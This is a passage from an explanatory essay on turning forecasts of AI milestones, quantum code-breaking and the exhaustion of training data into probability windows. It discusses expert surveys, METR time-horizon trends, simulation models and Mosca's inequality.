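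He also thought the model was too confident about when Automated Coder would arrive. It gave a 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. These cuts of about ten points reduce the yearly hazard between those dates from about 20% to 13%. An error in the cumulative probability changes the hazard rate more when less probability remains, so the later part of any hazard calculation is less reliable.

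### Why step-by-step stories run early

A person writing a story about the future often picks the most likely next event, writes it down, and repeats. In the three-gap example, this produces a story in which every gap takes one year and the milestone arrives after three years. This is the most likely single story, but three other stories have exactly one long gap and end after seven years. Each of those has a 14% chance, and together they are twice as likely as the story without delays.

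If the gaps are independent, there is a 78% chance that events will move more slowly than in the step-by-step scenario, and they can't move faster. Real gaps can sometimes be shorter than expected, but there is much more room for delay.

Plans for ordinary projects have the same bias. In the house-building schedule in GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, the single-date calculation gives a finish of 10 February. GAO then gives each task a range of durations. Putting up drywall, for example, most likely takes four days but could take three or six. In thousands of simulations, the house is finished by 10 February only about 7% of the time. The expected date is 25 February, and a builder who wanted to be 70% sure of finishing on time would promise 2 March.

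House building is also delayed when a task can't start until the slowest of several others is finished. AI milestones may be like this too. If an ability requires three things that companies develop at the same time, and each has an independent 60% chance of being ready within a year, there is only a 22% chance that all three will be.

Costs work similarly. In GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the most likely costs of a drone's parts add up to $2.47 billion for 32 aircraft. That total has about a 15% chance of being enough, largely because the software, which most likely costs $35.5 million per aircraft, could cost $52.5 million but not much less than $32 million. *How To Make Your Cost Estimate* (2004), a conference presentation for cost estimators, puts such sums of most likely costs between the 20th and 30th percentiles in simulations and past projects.

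The Lifland and Jurkovic models show how far the most likely year can be from the median in AI forecasts. Counting the corrections of May 2025, the models produced four versions of Lifland's forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder, and the most likely year came before the median in all four. In the corrected version of the seven-gap model, 2027 and 2028 were the most likely years, with about equal probability, but the median was March 2030.

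A step-by-step story can still predict too late a date if the unlikely events it leaves out are mostly breakthroughs. Such stories tend to predict dates that are too early only when surprises cause delays more often than they create shortcuts. That is usually the case when building a house, but it is less certain for AI, where many forecasters have recently expected slower progress than occurred.

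### When arrival would do the most harm

The years when a milestone is likely may not be the years when it would do the most damage. To find when the expected harm is greatest, a forecaster multiplies the probability that the milestone arrives in each span by the harm it would do then, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Someone planning today should use today's probabilities rather than hazard rates, because the hazard rate for 2031 applies only if the milestone has not arrived before 2031.

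Suppose that arrival in the current presidential term would be twice as harmful as in the next, because governments would have had less time to prepare, and that arrival in any later term would be half as harmful as in the next. Kokotajlo's probabilities of 28%, 35%, 13% and 24% then become 51%, 32%, 6% and 11% of the expected harm. The next term is still the high-risk window, but the current term now accounts for most of the harm. Even a modest difference in preparedness would put the current term ahead of the next, as long as it made arrival in the current term more than 1.25 times as harmful.

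Earlier isn't obviously worse, though. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It considers an AI takeover more likely if automation comes early, since progress afterwards would probably be faster and institutions would have less warning. But it estimates that, without a takeover, the 2035 world would go 30–50% better than the 2027 one and 55–90% better than the 2045 one, mainly because early automation makes it easier for a few people to seize power and late automation gives authoritarian countries more influence. On these numbers, harm falls and then rises again. Forethought says the estimates might have come out differently on another day.

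Harm is also different from leverage, which is how much a person's work can change the outcome. A year could be terrible yet offer nobody a chance to help. *Timelines to what?* (2026) shows how much leverage can matter by reweighting rough estimates that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed. The estimates cover when the most important decisions about AI will happen, and the paper gives years before 2029 three times the usual weight and years after 2036 one-third the usual weight.

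| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The leverage weights make the first period matter most instead of the last. The post applies them to a person choosing between a policy job now and a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Without the weights, the job is worth 60 points and the degree 63. With them, the job is worth 87 and the degree 61. The weights reverse the result, although the post says they are crude, adapted from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and "quite possibly" totally wrong.

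A simpler way to allow for harm is to plan for an earlier percentile. *AI Risk timelines* (2026) argues that because AGI could cause human extinction, the deadline for preventing catastrophe should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the median. Whether 10% is the right figure depends on how much worse it is to be ready too late than too early. Waiting past the 10% date is a mistake if the milestone has already arrived and saves money if it hasn't, which is nine times as likely. The 10% date is therefore the best deadline if being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early. If it is only three times as bad, the best deadline is the 25% date, which in Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast was late 2028.

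## Where do the probabilities in a window come from?

Everything in the last section depends on Kokotajlo's 28% for the current presidential term and Halstead's 60% by January 2030, but we haven't yet explained where such numbers come from. Forecasters get them by asking people, extending a trend or running a simulation, and many published windows mix these methods. Surveys about human-level AI give ranges of many decades, while a trend line can give a specific month. Some of that difference in width reflects real knowledge, but a lot of it comes from the method used.

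### Asking researchers

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, each respondent supplies three points on a probability curve. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), half of the respondents estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimate how many years it will take for that chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution, a curve with a long right tail, to each person's three points. They average these curves, so the pooled chance for 2040 is the mean of everyone's chance for 2040.

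The two forms of the question measure the same belief but get different answers. People who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight them equally. The well-known date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and 2057.

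One possible cause is that the fixed-probability form gives people no way to say that the event may never happen. Anyone who names a year for the 90% point has accepted that the chance gets that high. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both forms to ask 582 AI researchers when AI would have subjective experiences. The median chance given for this happening by 2100 was 70%, yet the median year given for the chance reaching 90% was also 2100. Dreksler and colleagues suspect that the missing "never" option pulled some dates earlier. But they found no significant difference between the two forms in the median dates, so the effect in the AI Impacts survey may not carry over to other questions.

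Changing "tasks" to "occupations" shifts the answers more than changing the form of the question does. The date moves from 2047 for tasks to 2116 for occupations. This gap is hard to defend, because occupations consist of tasks, yet gaps of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues point out that only the tasks question, on HLMI, told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the occupations question had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

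The survey doesn't show which answer is closer to what researchers believe, or whether they have a settled belief. A forecaster who uses the survey should treat the gap between the answers as part of the uncertainty, instead of picking the date they prefer.

### Pooling the answers

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed the 2023 survey answers. The median answer for the number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI was 50, but a few people gave such large numbers that the mean was about 457,000. This is why nobody averages the years directly. Averaging the probabilities avoids the problem because no probability can exceed 100%.

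Adamczewski treated the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of the same question and gave them equal weight. He also took the median of people's probabilities for each year instead of the mean.

| Question | Pooling | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
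| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, against the published 2116.)

The combined range is 55 years wide, while the range for occupations alone is almost 800. The narrower range doesn't mean that the experts agree. Suppose three forecasters are certain that a milestone will arrive in 2030, 2050 and 2090. Averaging their curves gives each date a one-third chance, which leaves a sixty-year range. Taking the median of their curves at each date gives a 0% chance that the milestone has arrived before 2050 and 100% afterwards, because at least two of the three always agree on whether it has arrived. The pooled forecast then puts the milestone in 2050 with certainty, although the forecasters disagree by decades.

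Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and recommends showing the spread of opinion next to it. The middle half of the experts put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. If any of those experts might be right, a window for planning should reflect their disagreement, and the mean does this better than the median.

The choice of curve made much less difference. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. In one case, the fit turned a respondent's 90% chance into 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched all three points exactly, the pooled result hardly changed.

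He also found that, of seven articles that reported either date from the survey, six gave only the one for tasks and one gave both. He would rather people quoted two points than a median alone, for instance that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103.

### What the 2026 panel expects

*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports the results of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey of April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they will agree by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

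The date 2050 is easy to misquote, because it applies only if agreement comes this century. Multiplying the conditional figures by 80% gives the overall chances:

| Date | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is in the late 2050s, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The conversion is rough because it multiplies the medians of separate answers, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to the other. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

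The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion. Under its definition, AGI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could have such a system internally for a year before anyone outside could vote on it. Panelists might then disagree about whether it met the standard in every occupation. The 20% probability left over at 2100 therefore includes futures in which AGI exists but the panel can't agree that it does. These delays make the forecast dates later than the dates for the ability itself, but nobody asked the panel how much later.

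### Extending a trend

A trend forecast starts with measurements instead of opinions. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide its range should be. They model the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where y is the logarithm of the cost and μ is the drift, the average change per year. The shock n is random, with a typical size K. Shocks never fade in this model. After a bad year, the forecast starts again from the worse position.

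To forecast τ years ahead, one estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is

((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term in the last bracket, τ, comes from the accumulation of new shocks. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The two are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast covers a longer period than its data, most of the expected error comes from the drift estimate. With five years of data, the typical error at twenty years is about nine times the error at one year. With sixteen years, it is about six and a half times.

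Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 such forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to beer. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Allowing for autocorrelation, meaning that a good year tends to follow a good year, fixed the mismatch. Without that correction, the forecast ranges would have been about 30% too narrow. Beyond eleven years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

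The test makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because the costs of those 13 showed no clear improvement over the whole record, which a forecaster working at the time wouldn't have had.

Their example is the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. Using 33 years of data, they estimated about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. The same formula can produce a timing window. If the milestone is half the 2013 price, extending the trend gives a wait of about seven years. The chance that the price is at or below that level reaches 10% after about three years and 90% after 23 or 24. Although the errors are symmetric in the logarithm of the price, the date has a long right tail, because when the trend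 is slow, it takes many years to make up for a run of bad shocks or a drift weaker than estimated.

### When will AI's time horizon reach a working year?

For AI, the most widely used trend is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs each AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success.

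In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the horizon is H now and doubles every d months, it reaches a threshold L after

d × log₂(L/H) months.

The table applies this from 20 November 2026, with a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000. The second doubling time is seven months, the average since 2019 according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

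| Threshold (50% success) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten working years | 9.5 | September 2029 | June 2032 |

For the one-year threshold, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 21 months. At the faster pace, the choice between a one-month and a ten-year threshold moves it by about two years. Varying both gives a range of nearly five years, although every cell uses the same starting measurement. The table has no probabilities, so to turn it into a timing window, a forecaster has to say how likely each pace and each threshold is.

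The threshold is the harder of the two to estimate. Kokotajlo's requirement for Automated Coder (AC) fell by two thirds in a single update, and Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to AC. Unlike METR's self-contained, computer-scorable tasks, real jobs involve other people, a lot of background knowledge and results that are hard to score. METR also warns that a horizon is an average over uneven abilities. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

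Kokotajlo also requires 80% success, and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is a fifth as long, reaching any threshold takes 2.3 more doublings, which adds eight months at the current pace and sixteen at the older one.

The estimated doubling time depends on how far back one looks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (August 2025) put it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. The latest figure is about 110 days. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved with more history, up to the sixteen years they could properly test, as one would expect when the drift is stable. Here the drift seems to be changing, so old data may mislead, but recent data cover too little time to estimate it well.

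If the pace keeps changing, the dates change again. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working year in about 17 months instead of 22, and ten working years in 23 instead of 34. Taken literally, this pattern makes the horizon infinite after three years. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the horizon reaches the same two lengths in 29 and 53 months. With only a few recent doublings to go on, a forecaster can't easily tell these cases apart.

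Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report on the speedup at Anthropic as finding no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, which is a reason to take the accelerating case seriously. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders who use the estimate can't check much of the reasoning behind it, which is a reason for a wider range.

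### Errors in the measurement

The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on the older set of tasks. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months at the current pace. METR has since marked measurements above 16 hours on that set as unreliable, and the November figures use new, harder tasks.

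*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human times. Some of these times are based on very few attempts, and METR had to estimate others because no human succeeded at the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. For thresholds as close as the one-year threshold, an error in the horizons matters more than an error in the doubling time, since a 10% error in the doubling time moves the one-year date by only about two months.

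Multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor may not always make the task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that it does. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted across the flat stretch treats some easy doublings as if they were as hard as the others. That is a reason to distrust the line, but it doesn't show that progress will slow, since above 30 minutes the relationship between human time and difficulty was close to the straight line METR assumes.

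Trends and opinions can also be compared directly. The 2026 panel forecast when an AI would have an 80% horizon of eight hours. When the survey opened in April, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours, or 2.4 doublings short of eight. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. For the experts to be right, each doubling would have to take roughly a year and a half to two years, far longer than the average since 2019. They may have expected the trend to break, or they may not have extrapolated it.

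### Running a simulation

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead use the AI Futures Model, which combines trends with assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development. Its central quantity is effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the software uses it. As effective compute grows, AI becomes more capable and speeds up research, which makes the software more efficient.

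Each author gives a range for every uncertain input. In each run, the computer draws one value from every range, simulates the loop and records when AC arrives. After many runs, the dates form an arrival distribution, and the 10% date is the date by which a tenth of the runs have reached AC.

One of the model's inputs is the amount of effective compute that AC requires. The forecasters first estimated this from time horizons. Since August 2026 they have had two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They prefer uplift because they are much less unsure what level of uplift corresponds to AC than what time horizon does.

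Lifland and colleagues also describe a simple version with three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed from AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Here is what happens when one input changes at a time:

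| Input changed | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4, as in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2, the top of a range METR measured | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

The date depends most on how much AI already helps, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate it. METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. Raising the requirement for AC from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months, a much smaller effect than the threshold has with time horizons.

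### Why the median run isn't the median result

A single run with every input at its median, like the one behind the newspaper reports of a delay, gives the median result for a few simple formulas, but not when the model takes the earliest or latest of several dates or adds up uncertain waits.

An invented model has two independent waits, one for each of two methods. Each wait is lognormal with a median of four years and a log standard deviation of 1, like the forecast at the start. If AC needs only one method to succeed, a run with median inputs gives four years. But there is a 75% chance that at least one method has succeeded by then, and the true median is 2.3 years. If AC needs both, the same run gives four years, but the true median is 6.9. A large model can contain both kinds of structure, so it is unclear in advance whether its median run will be earlier or later than the true median.

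The authors adjust the simulated distribution before publishing a forecast as their own. Halstead's changes, such as a minimum gap between AC and top-expert-dominating AI, were for things the model leaves out. Other evidence is hard to put into a model. In their April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automated research sooner than they do. They reason that if nobody at the companies thought AC possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there think it possible must be at least some evidence for it.

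These adjustments and the inputs both depend on opinion, so authors who share a model can still give very different intervals, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did in August 2026. Halstead's 80% interval for AC ran from January 2027 to January 2050, with a median of January 2029, and its width was between those of the other two. The simulation keeps each author's beliefs consistent and shows which matter most, but it can't determine how uncertain an author should be about the inputs.

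### Which source for which horizon?

A trend works best for a measurable threshold a year or two away. Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests that once a forecast extends further ahead than the trend has lasted, uncertainty about the slope is the main source of error. The fast growth in time horizons began around 2024, so that trend gives decent guidance until about 2029 and little after that.

Simulation is more useful for the next several years, when AI's effect on its own development could make a straight-line extrapolation badly wrong. It also suits milestones, like AC, that no single measurement tracks. Beyond a decade or so, timing depends on whether current methods stall, what governments do and whether the event happens at all. Trends contain almost no information about those, and a simulation's results just reflect its assumptions. Surveys at least collect many people's guesses, but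 they deserve limited trust because forecasters can share a mistake for a long time. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Every range from a model depends on the model being right. Forecasters can allow for doubt about a model by giving it a weight and mixing its distribution with a much broader one. Suppose that, according to a model, a milestone is equally likely to occur at any time in the five years from January 2028. The model's author gives it a weight of 75% and puts the other 25% on a distribution spread evenly over the fifty years from the same date.

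| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | July 2028 | July 2030 | July 2032 |
| With 25% doubt | August 2028 | March 2031 | January 2058 |

The median moves by less than nine months, but the late end moves by more than 25 years. A forecaster who adds five years to each side to be safe would put too much probability on the years just outside the model's range and too little on the distant ones. This alternative also gives 2027 zero probability, which few people could justify. If the model might be missing a faster route, some probability should go before its earliest date.

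Agreement between methods reduces doubt only to the extent that their errors are independent. Lifland and colleagues were surprised that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for AC, and found it "somewhat encouraging". But the three methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute AC needs. They share the rest of the model, including how fast effective compute grows, so an error there would shift all three dates together.

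Older technologies show how strong this effect can be. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares cost forecasts that extend the trend over time with forecasts based on cumulative production, which assume a different reason for falling costs. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts' errors had the same sign and a similar size, so their agreement did not confirm that either was accurate.

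## How have other technologies been forecast as ranges?

Forecasters have published ranges of years for when a quantum computer could break common encryption, when AI developers could run out of human-written text, and when fusion power could become commercial. The first and last years mean something different in each forecast, even though the ranges look alike.

### A machine that can break encryption

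Much of the internet's security relies on RSA and similar methods, which work because ordinary computers can't factor very large numbers in a reasonable time, but a good enough quantum computer could. Since 2019, the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, has surveyed experts about when such a computer will exist. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ write the survey reports.

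*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) uses expert estimates to forecast when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 encryption within 24 hours. Each expert picks a range of likelihoods for several periods from 5 to 30 years. Mosca and Piani then calculate two averages, one from the top of everyone's ranges and one from the bottom.

The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (March 2026), gives averages of 28% and 49% for the next ten years, and 51% and 70% for the next fifteen. The median date is therefore between about 2035 and 2040.

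It would be easy to read "28–49%" as the range of expert opinion, but the experts disagreed much more than that. The security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, gives counts from which one can work out the ten-year answers:

| Chance within ten years | Experts |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | 7 |
| 5–30% | 6 |
| 30–70% | 7 |
| Over 70% | 6 |

The two averages differ because the answer options were ranges. An expert who chose the middle option was counted as 30% in the lower average and 70% in the upper one, even if they had a precise figure in mind.

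### How the estimate moved

The upper average for ten years has risen in every edition since 2022. It was 27% that year, according to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, then 31%, 34% and 49%.

The first two increases may not reflect any change of mind. Each edition covers a ten-year period that starts and ends a year later than the one before. In 2024, the upper averages were 14% for five years and 34% for ten, so the chance grew by about four percentage points a year over the second half of the period. An expert who learned nothing in the following year, except that no such machine had appeared, would add about four points for the extra year at the end and subtract one or two for the year that had passed. The ten-year chance would rise by roughly three points, much as it did in 2023 and 2024.

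The 15-point rise in the latest edition is too large to come from a few experts switching options. When one of 26 experts moves from 5–30% to 30–70%, the upper average rises by only 1.5 points, so the whole increase would take about ten such moves. Ivezic suspects that some of the rise is noise, because the panel shrank from 37 experts in 2023 to 26, and a few people switching options can move the averages. A change in who answered could more easily have produced the whole increase.

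The experts also had good reasons to revise their estimates. In 2019, researchers estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google reduced the estimate to under a million. By then, Google's Willow processor had combined physical qubits into a "logical" qubit that lasted more than twice as long as the best physical one. After the survey closed, another design reduced the estimate to under 100,000, though it relied on aggressive assumptions.

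A lower requirement can bring the date forward by years even if the hardware improves no faster. If the number of usable qubits doubles every two years, a tenfold cut in the requirement saves 3.3 doublings, or more than six years. Ivezic argues that an annual survey can't keep up with such changes and that security managers should also track measured capabilities. Those measurements are also limited, because a count of qubits on paper doesn't show how soon anyone can build them and control their errors.

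A forecast range also depends on which event is being forecast. Shaw argues in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that a quantum computer will threaten elliptic-curve encryption, another widely used method, much earlier than RSA-2048. A company that relies on elliptic curves could therefore be vulnerable before the survey's event happens. The first machine may also be kept secret. Most of the 22 experts who answered a question about covert research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

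Other forecasts give quite different dates. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) combines hardware trends, falling requirements and expert surveys into a single distribution, and keeps its two separate peaks instead of averaging them away. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Researchers Forecast 60% Probability of Quantum Threat to Bitcoin Spending* seems to describe the same forecast, with a one in six chance by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. That puts the median in the 2040s, well after the survey's. When a distribution has two peaks, the median can fall between them, in years that are themselves unlikely.

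Project Eleven (2026), a company that works on protecting digital assets from quantum computers, gives a baseline arrival date of 2033, an "optimistic" date of 2030 and a "pessimistic" date of 2042. Readers can't tell from those labels whether the chance of arrival between 2030 and 2042 is, say, 50% or 95%.

Many of these forecasters have a commercial interest in the subject. evolutionQ discloses in the Global Risk Institute's full *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* that it offers quantum-safe security products, and Ivezic runs a consulting firm in the same field. The survey's answers come from outside researchers, which provides some protection against bias, but evolutionQ still chooses the question and how to average the answers.

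### Mosca's inequality

Someone can copy encrypted messages today and store them until a quantum computer can read them. An organization therefore has to finish changing its encryption well before the machine exists. Mosca expressed this as a simple inequality. Action is already late if

x + y > z,

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the organization needs to change its encryption, and z is the number of years until the machine exists.

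Suppose a hospital starts changing its systems in January 2027 and needs ten years to finish. Its records must stay secret for five years after it sends them. The last vulnerable records go out at the end of 2036 and must stay secret until the end of 2041, so x + y is 15. If the machine arrives in January 2039, z is 12, and the hospital is three years late. Anyone who copied the records it sent from 2034 to 2036 can read them while they are still sensitive. To prevent this, the hospital would have had to start by January 2024.

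The hospital doesn't know z, but it can use the survey's probabilities. They give a 51–70% chance that the machine arrives within fifteen years. If the hospital could finish in five years instead of ten, x + y would fall to ten years, and the chance of the machine arriving within that time would be 28–49%. These are the chances that the records become readable. The harm also depends on whether anyone copied them.

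Ten years is a realistic estimate of how long a large organization needs to change its encryption. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* that past changes took 10 to 20 years. An organization has to find everywhere it uses the old methods, and often has to wait for its suppliers to update their products.

### Which date did governments plan for?

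In 2022, the US government set 2035 as its target for moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) brought part of that target forward in June 2026. Agencies must now protect their most important systems by the end of 2030 for key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, and by the end of 2031 for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The extra year for signatures makes sense under Mosca's inequality, because storing old signatures doesn't help a forger who has no quantum computer yet.

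The remaining federal systems have until 2035 to switch to post-quantum cryptography. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's technical plan for the switch. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST will discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

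The deadline for the most important systems fits the early end of the survey's range much better than the median. In the 2024 edition, even the upper average gave only about a 14% chance of the machine within five years, and the latest median is five to ten years after 2030. But officials didn't publish a calculation linking the deadline to a probability. The budget director's memo to agencies, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), mentions only that progress may yield the machine "in the coming decade". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) attributes the faster timetable to an "accelerating quantum industry". It is therefore an inference that officials planned for the early end, though a fairly safe one, since they could have left the target at 2035 if they were planning for the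 median.

Other governments have chosen similar dates. Australia plans to finish by 2030 and Canada by 2031 or 2035, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. The European Union wants operators of critical infrastructure to finish by the end of 2030. Google's target date is 2029 and the G7's is 2034, according to TechRadar's *The quantum countdown*.

Even a 2030 deadline is late for some secrets. If an agency sends a file under the old encryption at the end of 2030 and the contents must stay secret for ten years, they are safe only if no quantum computer can break that encryption before the end of 2040, which is less likely than not according to the survey. Agencies may also miss the deadline. NIST published the new standards in August 2024, so agencies have a little over six years to finish a job that has usually taken at least ten. EconoTimes reports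 that in October 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that none of 24 agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it checked.

### When will AI developers run out of human text?

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and the training sets have grown far faster than people write new text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast when a single model's training set would be as large as the usable stock of text. Their 80% interval is 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028.

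They measured text in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. For supply, they estimated the size of the public web, removed text too poor to be useful, and allowed for a model's ability to learn from the same text several times. This gave about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. For demand, they combined two projections, one extending the past growth of training sets and the other based on how much computing power developers would have.

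A tenfold range for the supply sounds too wide to be useful, but demand was growing so fast that it makes only a few years' difference. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and a year later Alibaba used about 36 trillion for Qwen3, or 2.4 times as many. If training sets kept growing at that rate, they would reach the three estimates of the stock on these dates:

| Usable stock | Date reached |
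|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | Mid-2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | Autumn 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | Early 2029 |

Two models provide little evidence for a growth rate. Some of Qwen3's training text was also written by AI, so these dates are probably too early for human text alone. Epoch's wider interval also allows for uncertainty about future growth.

Epoch had already pushed its forecast back once. In 2022, it expected developers to run out of high-quality text, such as books and news articles, probably before 2026. By 2024, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as those sources, and that developers could reuse text more than Epoch had assumed. The later date therefore came mostly from a larger estimate of usable text, not from a slowdown at AI companies.

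At the end of 2026, less than a year of the interval has passed, and the median date is still in the future. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has already trained a model on the whole stock, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their training sets. The forecast assumes that past trends in training continue, but developers now also train models on AI-written text and on problems whose answers a computer can check. If these replace enough human text, developers may never use the whole stock, and the forecast's 80% figure wouldn't apply because its assumption would be false.

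### Fusion power

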